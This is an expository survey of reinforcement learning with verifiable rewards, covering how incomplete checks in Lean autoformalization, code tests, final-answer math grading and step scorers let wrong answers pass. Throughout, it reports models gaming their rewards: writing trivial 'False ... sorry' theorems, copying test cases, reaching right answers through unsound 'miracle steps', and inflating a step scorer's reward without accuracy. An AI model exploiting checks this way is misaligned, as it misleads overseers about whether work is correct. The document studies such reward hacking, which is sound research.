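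Faulty statements can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. One proving model then solved three of them and another solved two, where neither had solved any before. They also found that models scored lower on a repaired version of ProofNet than on the original, which contains weakened statements.

The two kinds of fault should affect training differently. If a statement is impossible to prove, every attempt fails and GRPO gets no training signal. A statement with contradictory assumptions does give a signal, because a proof that derives the contradiction passes. Training on many such statements could teach a model to look for contradictions first. But this habit would earn no reward on sound statements, so it should spread less easily than answering with a list, which passes on every train puzzle.

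### Training models to translate into Lean

Writing formal statements by hand is slow, so developers train models to do it, a task known as autoformalization. Lean can check that the model's statement compiles, meaning that its grammar and types are valid. But the aim is a faithful translation, one that means the same as the original, so compiling is a surface constraint.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, trained translators with GRPO and tested what happens when part of the reward is missing. In their full method, an answer earns 1 only if it compiles and a language model judges it consistent with the original problem. These are the results on ProofNet for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters:

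| Reward | Compiles | Judged consistent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Consistency only | 0.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Both required | 35.6% | 57.1% | 26.2% |

When training checked only whether the output compiled, the model soon wrote the same trivial statement for every problem. In Huang and colleagues' example, the theorem is just "False", followed by "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts instead of a proof. When training checked only consistency with the original problem, the model copied the problem in ordinary language, which kept the meaning but was not Lean. Training with both checks raised the share of translations that passed both from about 4% to 26.2%.

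The consistency judge also makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, their main judge in training, on reference translations and on versions to which another model had deliberately added errors. On ProofNet problems, it accepted 76.8% of the right translations and rejected 93.5% of the wrong ones, for a Youden's index of 0.70. On a problem the model always gets wrong, however, a few false acceptances supply the entire training signal. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that it accepts at least one translation in a group of eight that compile but are wrong.

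Huang and colleagues checked whether their model had learned to exploit the judge. Of the translations that compiled, human reviewers accepted 38.8% and a smaller Qwen judge accepted 50.4%. The gap was nearly the same for an existing translator that they had not trained, at 25.0% and 37.4%, so they found no evidence of reward hacking. The comparison is somewhat indirect, since DeepSeek-V3 supplied the rewards in most of their training and may miss different errors than Qwen does.

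Another way to reward meaning is to translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original problem. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) used this reward with GRPO. In some cases the back-translator repeated the original problem word for word, which satisfied the surface constraint of similarity and earned a perfect reward whatever the Lean statement contained.

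Enumeration also turns up when models write formal descriptions of what a program should do. *AuXSpec* (2026) rewards such descriptions in stages, some of which test them on given inputs. A model could pass these stages by copying the test cases into its answer or by treating the test inputs as special cases, much like naming the eastbound trains. The reward therefore includes explicit rules that give these answers 0. Unlike renaming the trains, which blocks every answer that relies on the old names, these rules block only the shortcuts their designers thought of.

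### How often a compiling translation is faithful

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested whether Lean translations of 227 statements from university textbooks compiled and kept the original meaning. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 points out of 10 for faithfulness. Among the eight systems, the gap between compiling and acceptance was widest for an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search for definitions and revise its work after error messages from Lean. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% were accepted.

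Three human reviewers then examined all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. A majority confirmed 54 as wrong, about 27% of all the translations the agent got to compile. One of the original statements is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, but Lean's mathematical library assigns them the zero matrix as an inverse. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions without containing the identity, which makes the translation false even though the original statement is true.

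Most of the gap arose when the agent used Lean's error messages. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. Accepted translations also rose, from 45 to 127, so the feedback was useful. But averaged over the different combinations of tools, nearly half of the additional translations that compiled with this feedback got the meaning wrong. Although no training took place here, revising an answer until it compiles favours answers that compile, whether or not they are correct, just as a reward for compiling does.

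Zhang and colleagues got different results when they gave the same statements to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. The translations compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each model. A second review, by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, classified only 4 of the 54 rejected translations as real errors. These results call for caution because Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, GPT-5.2 had given different grades to the two translations in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

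Simple arithmetic explains why most rejections can be mistaken even if the judge is no worse than before. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If f and m are both 10%, 79% of rejections are real errors when the translator is wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% are when it is wrong 1% of the time. So a judge that is useful for training a weak translator would be wrong in most of its rejections once the translator became strong. In the second review, many of the wrongly rejected translations were equivalent but unusual ways of writing a statement. A model in training could learn to avoid these and lose little accuracy, just as the arithmetic models learned to avoid a rejected formula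 marker.

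## Programs and puzzles tested by incomplete checks

Programming contests usually print a few example tests with each problem and keep the rest hidden. A program that gives the wrong output on an example is certainly wrong, but one that passes every example may still fail a hidden test. Like the check on the four-house puzzle, the example tests are a one-sided check, meaning that only their rejections are reliable.

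### How often a pass is wrong

Xu and colleagues measured one-sidedness with two conditional probabilities:

- q_pos = P(wrong | passed), the share of passing answers that are wrong
- q_neg = P(wrong | rejected), the share of rejected answers that are wrong

Answers were sampled from Qwen3-4B before any training, put through a check that takes little compute, and then graded against a full set of tests or a known solution. TACO, CodeContests and LiveCodeBench are collections of programming problems, and OlympiadBench contains competition mathematics.

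| Task | Cheap check | Wrong answers caught | q_pos | q_neg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% | 100% |
| CodeContests | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% | 100% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 89.2% | 24.0% | 100% |
| ZebraLogic | Layout and permitted values | 34.8% | 73.0% | 100% |
| OlympiadBench | The model looks for its own errors | 12.5% | 46.3% | 95.8% |

The checks in the first four rows test only necessary conditions, so right answers always pass. q_neg is therefore 100%, and Youden's index J equals the share of wrong answers caught. The public tests have a J of about 0.9, although CodeContests has only 1.9 of them per problem, compared with 12 tests in the full set.

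Even when a check has a high J, many of the programs that pass it can be wrong. The tests for TACO catch 88% of wrong programs, yet almost two thirds of the programs that pass are wrong. These figures imply that only about 6% of the model's TACO programs were right, so the wrong programs that pass outnumber the right ones. On CodeContests, where about a quarter of the programs were right, a much smaller share of those that pass a similar check are wrong.

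### Learning only from rejections

If only the rejections are reliable, a developer could train on those alone. Xu and colleagues' method, negative-only policy optimization (NOPO), makes rejected answers less likely and never rewards an answer for passing. But making one answer less likely makes others more likely, and a rejection doesn't show which others those should be. If the penalty is too strong, the model may start failing in new ways.

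NOPO limits the push in two ways. It compares each rejected answer's probability under the current model, π, with its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref:

Δ(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

It also weights each group of G answers by the share that passed. If m answers passed, the loss for the group is

L = (m/G) · (1/G) · Σ (2/β) log(1 + e^(βΔ(yᵢ))), summed over the rejected answers

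Xu and colleagues set β, which controls how soon the push fades, to 0.1. The derivative of each term with respect to log π(y | x) is 2/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). This equals 1 at the start, when both models give y the same probability, and falls to 0.54 at Δ = −10 and 0.09 at Δ = −30. An answer can run to thousands of tokens, so slightly lowering each token's probability is enough to reach these values.

Five of the eight answers to the four-house puzzle passed and three failed. The group weight is therefore 5/8, and each rejected answer starts with a downward push of 5/8 × 1/8, or 0.078. The five passing answers, four of which are wrong, get no direct push, whereas GRPO gave each of them +0.77. The total push on a group with m passing answers is m(8 − m)/64. It is largest when half the answers pass (0.25), drops to 0.11 when only one passes, and is zero when all pass or all fail. GRPO, by contrast,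 reinforces a passing answer most strongly when it is the only one in its group.

In this kind of training, subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, so giving 0 for a pass and −1 for a failure is equivalent on average to giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. At the start of training, NOPO's average update on a single question should therefore point in the same direction as GRPO's. If each arrangement of the four houses had its own score, the common wrong arrangement would still gain the most, because it would receive most of the probability taken from answers that fail the check.

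NOPO's advantage probably comes from its other features. The fading push keeps the model near its starting point, and the group weight reduces the influence of questions the model rarely passes. Individual updates also differ, even where their averages match. GRPO raises the probability of the passing answers it sampled, while NOPO spreads the freed probability over everything else the model might have written, which should preserve more variety.

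### What negative-only training gained and lost

The results fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on CodeContests with the public tests and then drew 512 programs per problem, which they graded with the full tests. The table gives the pass@k scores:

| Training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 33.5% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 40.7% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
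| NOPO | 26.9% | 40.6% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

For a user who wants one program, GRPO is much better. NOPO overtakes it somewhere above four attempts and is far ahead at 512, where GRPO does worse than the untrained model. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's pass@1 was 25.3%, lower than GRPO's 29.4% and the untrained model's 26.0%.

Xu and colleagues' main comparison uses pass@16, which favours NOPO. With the 4-billion-parameter model, NOPO averaged 52.9% over the five tasks and GRPO averaged 48.9%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 52.1% for NOPO and 48.3% for GRPO. GRPO scored higher in one of the ten comparisons, on OlympiadBench with the larger model. The check on that benchmark catches only about one wrong answer in eleven, which leaves NOPO little to learn from. Removing the group weight lowered the larger model's average score by 2.8 points.

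These scores come from the problems the models trained on, although training never used the hidden tests or known solutions. The transfer results are therefore more informative. On three other programming collections, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 29.5% at pass@16 after training on CodeContests with NOPO and 23.3% after training with GRPO, compared with 23.7% without this training. NOPO also lowered the share of wrong programs among those that passed the public tests, from 20.7% to 16.6%, while GRPO raised it. No update directly penalized those hidden errors, so learning to avoid visible mistakes seems to have removed some hidden ones too.

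Training mostly on failures can become unstable, and the model's output may grow steadily more random if training runs too long. Xu and colleagues monitored for this and evaluated the last version of the model saved before it happened.

### A preregistered test of leaky tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang changed the tests and kept the algorithm fixed, a more direct check of whether weak tests ruin training, as GRPO's losses at many attempts might suggest. One group of runs earned rewards from the original MBPP tests, about three per problem. The other group used only the extra tests from an extended version, MBPP+, about 105 per problem. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds each.

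Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparison and the rules for judging it before seeing any results. Under those rules, the weak tests would count as doing no serious harm if the data ruled out an accuracy loss of more than 1.5 points on 292 new problems, graded with extra tests. Without preregistration, a researcher could easily conclude "no harm" by choosing a favorable comparison after seeing the results.

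The training reward was inflated by 8.4 points, but accuracy on the new problems was only 0.20 points lower than with the extra tests (upper confidence limit 0.75 points). The share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests rose only slightly during training, from 14.5% to 15.2%. Two other small models showed no growth in this share over 800 steps, although the data for one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, were too noisy to rule out a modest rise.

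Training added only 2.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy on new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, an extended version of another set of short Python problems, so there was little gain to lose. A loss of 0.75 points would still be about a third of the combined gain. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large loss than against a smaller one that would still matter.

Many of the apparent errors also came from mistakes in the extra tests. Zhang planned to check by hand a sample of the accepted programs that failed these tests, but the labelling procedure failed quality control twice. An audit of all 2,821 programs replaced it and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Others failed because an extra test rejected correct code, used an input the problem did not allow, expected a different convention or ran out of time. If the 47.6% holds throughout, only about 7% of all accepted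 programs were wrong.

The remaining errors seem to have come from habits the model had before training. On most of the problems where the tests kept accepting wrong programs, untrained models already produced the characteristic wrong outputs. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on a single trick. The weak tests still misdirected some updates. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extra tests, so GRPO reinforced only wrong programs.

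### Why both findings can hold

Xu and colleagues compared algorithms using the same weak check, whereas Zhang kept the algorithm fixed and varied the check. Because Xu and colleagues never trained GRPO on the full tests, we can't tell from their results how much of its loss at 512 attempts came from the check accepting wrong answers. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR narrows the range of a model's answers even when the rewards are correct.

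The two experiments also measured accuracy differently. Zhang reports the average share of correct programs, which corresponds to pass@1, and GRPO did well on that measure in Xu and colleagues' experiment too. If the weak tests had reduced the variety of the programs, Zhang's comparison would not have shown it. Training one model with GRPO on weak tests and another on full tests, then comparing their pass@k at large k, would distinguish between the two explanations.

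The results conflict on whether wrong acceptances grow, since GRPO raised their share on CodeContests but left it flat on MBPP. Problem difficulty may explain the difference. MBPP tasks are short, and a program that passes three tests is usually a genuine attempt at the task and nearly correct. On contest problems, a program can more easily pass two examples without solving the general case. The gaps in MBPP's tests also have no common trigger that a model could learn once and use everywhere, such as the word "python" in the arithmetic experiments.

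### Repairing the tests

The obvious remedy is better tests. Zhang calculates that repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 MBPP problems would remove about half of the wrong acceptances. Some of those repairs would have to correct the extra tests instead of the original ones.

More tests help only if they catch mistakes that models make. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a method that has a language model write nearly correct programs, then looks for tests that expose their faults. The method groups tests by which faulty programs they catch, so that the final set covers different kinds of error.

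Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, started from programs that people had submitted to contests. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate inputs, and the researchers sampled 15 candidate tests from each program. They kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on its output, which produced 430,215 new correctness tests. When a supposedly correct solution fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the solution may be mislabeled, or the problem may be unsuitable. The researchers filtered out doubtful cases of every kind and kept 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems.

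Three projects from 2025 report that better tests improve the trained model. *HARDTESTGEN*, which covers 26,600 contest problems, found large gains after reinforcement learning with tests that catch subtle bugs. *CodeContests+* found that better tests helped when training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DAPO's objective. *Klear-CodeTest* compared 16 generated tests per problem with 16 public ones and found better results with the generated tests. This comparison isolates the effect of the tests less well, because the two runs also executed programs in different sandboxes and selected their 3,000 training problems separately.

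Zhang's finding looks like an exception to these results, since about a hundred extra tests per problem raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Small models on short tasks may benefit little from finer feedback, and solutions to contest problems contain more subtle bugs to catch. Zhang recommends repairing tests mainly to make the reward a reliable measurement, which is a good reason even where accuracy does not improve.

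### The ceiling on repeated sampling

An incomplete check also limits what a developer can achieve without any training. In repeated sampling, a model keeps writing answers until one passes, which the developer then uses. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) helped popularize the method. In that paper, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of real software issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. But the same tests selected and graded the programs, so a wrong program that passed would have counted as a success.

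When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competition mathematics problems, at least one answer was right for 98.4% of them. The methods they tried for choosing a single answer reached only 41.4%. NOPO's 67% at 512 attempts is likewise the share of problems for which at least one program was right, but someone with only the public tests would still have to choose among the programs that pass.

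The ceiling follows from two numbers. Let c be the chance that a sample is correct and accepted, and w the chance that it is wrong and accepted. The check rejects everything else, with probability 1 − c − w. If samples are independent, the chance that the first accepted answer is correct is

c + (1 − c − w)c + (1 − c − w)²c + … = c/(c + w)

The terms cover success on the first attempt, on the second after one rejection, and so on. With a limit of N attempts, the chance of ending with a correct answer is

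S_N = c/(c + w) · (1 − (1 − c − w)^N)

which Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives as a special case of a formula for several models. More attempts make it likelier that something passes, but they cannot change the mix of right and wrong among the answers that do.

In the four-house puzzle, c is 1/8 and w is 4/8. One attempt gives the right arrangement 12.5% of the time and four give it 19.6% of the time. With more attempts, the rate approaches a ceiling of 20%, but the model has a 98.6% chance of writing the right arrangement at least once in 32 attempts. If w were zero, the ceiling would be 100% however many right answers the check rejected. Wrong rejections would then only add time, since the average number of attempts is 1/(c + w).

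Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first drew attention to this ceiling. They let models resample until a program passed HumanEval's or MBPP's original tests, then graded it with the extended tests. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. Several of these models would not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o answer even with unlimited attempts.

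The wrong programs often had ordinary bugs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted every number to an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs.

Iyengar's results look like the opposite of Stroebl and colleagues' because they measure the share of wrong programs that pass, rather than the share of passes that are wrong. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, which a fixed set of tests misses more often, but they also make fewer of them. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. Wrong programs then make up about 12% of the weak model's passes (0.0135 out of 0.1135) and 3% of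 the strong model's (0.031 out of 0.931).

### When another attempt does harm

Each problem has its own ceiling on accuracy, so averages over a whole set can mislead. Suppose that on an easy problem, 80% of samples are right and accepted, and no wrong ones pass. On a hard problem, 1% are right and accepted, and 9% are wrong and accepted. With one attempt at each, 10% of accepted programs are wrong on average. With unlimited attempts, both problems always yield an accepted program. The share of wrong programs then rises to 45%, because the hard problem's accepted program is wrong 90% of the time and the easy problem's is always right.

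Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a right one does good, the average net benefit per problem in this example is 0.36 with one attempt, 0.40 with two and 0.39 with three, and it falls towards 0.10 as attempts continue. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even when computing was treated as free. If errors are harmful enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

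The check's errors matter less when the model makes few attempts. Iyengar shows that with N attempts, false positives reduce accuracy by at most N times the false positive rate, compared with a check that accepts as many right answers but no wrong ones. For ten attempts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the reduction is at most one percentage point.

### Raising the threshold

Some checks give a score instead of a verdict, and the developer can demand a higher score before accepting an answer. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how far this raises the ceiling. Let π now stand for the model's accuracy on a question, and let s be the ratio between the acceptance rates of right and wrong answers as the threshold becomes so strict that almost nothing passes. The ceiling is then

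sπ/(sπ + 1 − π)

If 20% of answers are right and s is 10, the ceiling is 2/2.8, or 71%. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to get the highest scores, s is 1 and the ceiling is the original 20%. Only a threshold that accepts some right answers and no wrong ones removes the limit. Accuracy approaches the same ceiling when the highest-scoring of N answers is chosen and N grows.

Accuracy after a few attempts is a poor guide to accuracy after many. With few attempts, accuracy depends mainly on whether the check gives bad answers low scores, while with many it depends on which answers get the highest scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same early results can be followed by anything from complete failure to perfect accuracy. When they used two Qwen3 models to score answers to school mathematics problems, the results were equal at first but diverged as the number of attempts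 increased.

The ceiling also applies to an idealised form of training. Dorner and colleagues consider reinforcement learning that maximises the pass rate, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimal model never writes a rejected answer and keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among accepted ones. Its accuracy is therefore c/(c + w), which is 20% in the four-house puzzle, the same as fine-tuning on accepted answers would reach. GRPO without a penalty can end up lower, because it favours whichever accepted answer is already common.

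## Mathematics graded on the final answer alone

Better tests check more of what a program is supposed to do. But in mathematics, the usual check only compares a solution's final answer with an answer key, so the working goes unchecked no matter how good the key is.

A 2024 AIME problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. It asks for the greatest number less than the square of one diagonal for every such rhombus. The answer is 480. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, print a solution by Qwen2.5-32B that first declares the rhombus a square. Nothing in the problem justifies this, and if the rhombus were a square, the square of its diagonal would be 960. The model then placed a corner √2 times too far from the centre, which halved the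 result to 480.

A final-answer check gives this solution full reward. If it were the only pass in a group of eight, GRPO would assign an advantage of +2.65 to every step, including the false claim about the square and the misplaced corner.

### Six kinds of flawed solution

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning into six types. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base using PPO with a reward based on the final answer, then had it answer 170 questions from four benchmarks, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the types, and four human annotators revised them and labelled the solutions.

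| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless error | The working gives x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected precondition | The model divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | The model cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Answer without derivation ("miracle step") | After some confused steps, x = 1003 appears with no justification | 21 |
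| Overgeneralisation | The model tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | The model assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |

Some answer formats make it more likely that a wrong result will match the correct answer by coincidence. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a problem whose result is a fraction m/n often asks for m + n. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that arrived at a probability of 9/20 instead of the correct 7/22, but both give m + n = 29.

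Training should remove some of these flaws more readily than others. Cancelling digits gives the wrong result for most fractions, so a final-answer check will usually penalise the habit on other questions. Skipping the check for zero seldom changes an answer, so the model can keep doing it with little penalty.

To find out where underived answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely candidates. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The rate was 83% for problems whose solutions had a miracle step, compared with 63% for those whose solutions had other flaws. Because these answers are hard to guess, Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorized some of them during its original training, though they describe the evidence as correlational. A model that has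 memorized the answer can pass the check regardless of its working.

### How common flawed solutions are

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, drew 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning and had Claude, Anthropic's model, review the working. It found flaws in 26.28% of the right answers. Other counts differ widely:

| Right answers from | Judge | Share with flawed working |
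|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before reinforcement learning | Claude | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after GRPO | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B, after final-answer training | Human annotators | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B, after final-answer training | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% |

The last two rows describe the same 403 solutions, so the 8-point difference between them comes from changing the judge. Ye and colleagues call Claude's verdicts an approximate signal. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of annotators on solutions from two models. Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that the annotators had found flawed, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 that they considered sound, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong. The 98.1% precision that Mang and colleagues report is the share of Gemini's approvals that were correct, so it is little guide to the reliability of its flags.

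Human reviewers also disagree about what to count. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check each solution step by step but let them ignore slips that did not affect the answer. The share of right answers that came from flawed solutions was higher on harder benchmarks, and higher for general-purpose Llama models than for Qwen models specialised in mathematics. On AIME problems, even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share than a Llama model with 70 billion. One of the larger model's solutions describes calculations to be done in seven steps, carries out none of them and ends with the right answer, 245.

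The share was higher still when Wang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of many attempts had the right answer than when a reward model chose one attempt. They also tested whether models could identify the flawed solutions, and GPT-4o and two open models with about 70 billion parameters did poorly.

Stronger models make these mistakes too. Mang and colleagues gave 32 questions to four leading models of 2025 and had people review the solutions that reached the right answer. The reviewers found flaws in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These shares are probably much higher than on ordinary questions, because Mang and colleagues chose questions on which their own small model had reached the right answer only through flawed solutions. The solutions from o4-mini were also so terse that the reviewers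 sometimes struggled to judge them.

### The argument that final answers teach sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that final-answer training improves the reasoning as well, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Let p be the share of sampled solutions with sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound solution ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. The calculation is the same as for random errors in code training, with sound and unsound solutions in place of right and wrong answers. In a large group, the average advantages are

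- for sound reasoning, (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- for unsound reasoning, −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 30% of the solutions are sound, α is 0.8 and β is 0.1. Then the average reward is 0.31 and σ is 0.46, so a sound solution gets +1.06 on average and an unsound one −0.45. Sound reasoning becomes more common even though the check never looks at it.

The difference α − β is again Youden's index, this time for the final-answer check as a test of the reasoning. Wen and colleagues assume it is positive and call this assumption the "Logic Prior". They also assume large groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

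The assumption fails if a model has learned false ideas that happen to lead to right answers. Wen and colleagues suspect that this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to read. The assumption could also fail if the model has memorised an answer. It then gets the answer right whatever working it writes, so α equals β and training does not favour sound working. If the model is also more likely to make a mistake in a long derivation than when it goes straight to the memorised answer, β is larger than α and training favours skipping the derivation.

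Even when the assumption holds, the result applies to unsound solutions only on average. In the example above, an unsound method that always produces the right number gets (1 − 0.31)/0.46, or about +1.49, more than the average sound solution gets. Errors of this kind are systematic in Egashira and colleagues' sense, so a positive index does not guarantee that training will eliminate every unsound method.

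Wen and colleagues introduce CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled solutions has both the right answer and a sound chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems, and used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge each solution three times.

On ordinary pass@k, the untrained model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew, and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. Much of the untrained model's success at many attempts therefore seems to have come from correct answers reached by luck. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Wen and colleagues also found no clear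 gap at large K between a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and a version of it given further RLVR in mathematics.

Another of their experiments depends less on the judge. They fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on solutions written at different stages of RLVR. Solutions from later stages produced better copies, even when the judge had found errors in those solutions. A copy trained on the finished model's solutions came close to that model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME.

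But the reasoning can stop improving before it is reliably sound. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most training questions correctly almost every time. After about 400 steps, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers to a typical question in this group. When all the sampled answers to a question are correct, they give no training signal, so the flawed reasoning in the other 30% persists.

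### Rewarding the working with rubrics

Mang and colleagues tried to reward the working as well as the answer. Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, giving credit for steps such as checking the conditions of an operation and justifying the links between steps. The rubrics had to accept any valid method. Gemini then graded sample solutions, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce its scores. During reinforcement learning, this smaller model took the question, rubric and solution as input, and its score replaced the usual reward of 0 or 1. Rubrics are more common for tasks with no single right answer, but here they assess reasoning that the answer key doesn't cover.

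Each problem from the 2024 AIME was attempted 1,024 times. The share of problems with at least one right answer whose reasoning also passed Gemini's check rose from 26.7% after final-answer training to 62.6% after rubric training. When the reasoning was ignored, the share rose from about 58% to 84%. Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions that leave more room for slips.

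These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. The counts leave out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, which a rubric reward cannot discourage. The AIME set has only 30 problems, and a single mistaken approval among the many attempts at a problem is enough to count it as solved. If Gemini approves 9 in 304 flawed solutions and its errors are independent, a problem with 30 flawed solutions that reach the right answer has about a 60% chance of having at least one approved.

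The human labels show a smaller improvement. Annotators found flaws in 152 of 403 solutions with right answers after final-answer training, and in 153 of 457 after rubric training. The number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, while the number of flawed ones barely changed. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the value of the rubrics from that of learning from Gemini, a much stronger model.

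### Filtering answers by their step scores

Ye and colleagues used a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. Their method, PROF, uses these scores only to choose which answers to train on, and the rewards still come from the answer key alone. Suppose a model writes eight answers, five right and three wrong, and the update has room for four. PROF keeps the two right answers with the highest average step scores and two wrong answers, chosen either at random or for their low scores.

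When the PROF filter dropped half of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct answers, it removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning. Dropping answers at random would have removed 50%. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from about 26% to 18%, so the filter helps but leaves many of them in.

Ye and colleagues compared PROF with a reward that blends the final-answer result with the average step score. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks:

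| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 37.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| Final answers blended with step scores | 35.3% | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| PROF, scores used for right answers only | 40.2% | 50.6% | 25.4% |
| PROF, scores used for right and wrong answers | 39.6% | 51.7% | 22.7% |

PROF uses more compute than GRPO because it samples extra answers and scores their steps, but it still did better on the 7-billion-parameter model when both methods used the same amount of compute. By the most direct measure, PROF improved the reasoning only slightly. Claude found flawed reasoning in 6% of the correct answers after PROF training, compared with 8% after GRPO.

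The blended reward did worse than rewarding only final answers on all three models. The models learned to write long, repetitive solutions because adding steps that were easy to get right raised the average score.

### When a model learns to please the step scorer

A step scorer is also a check, and its mistakes matter most when its scores are the whole reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, with step scores as the only reward. With a scorer from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%.

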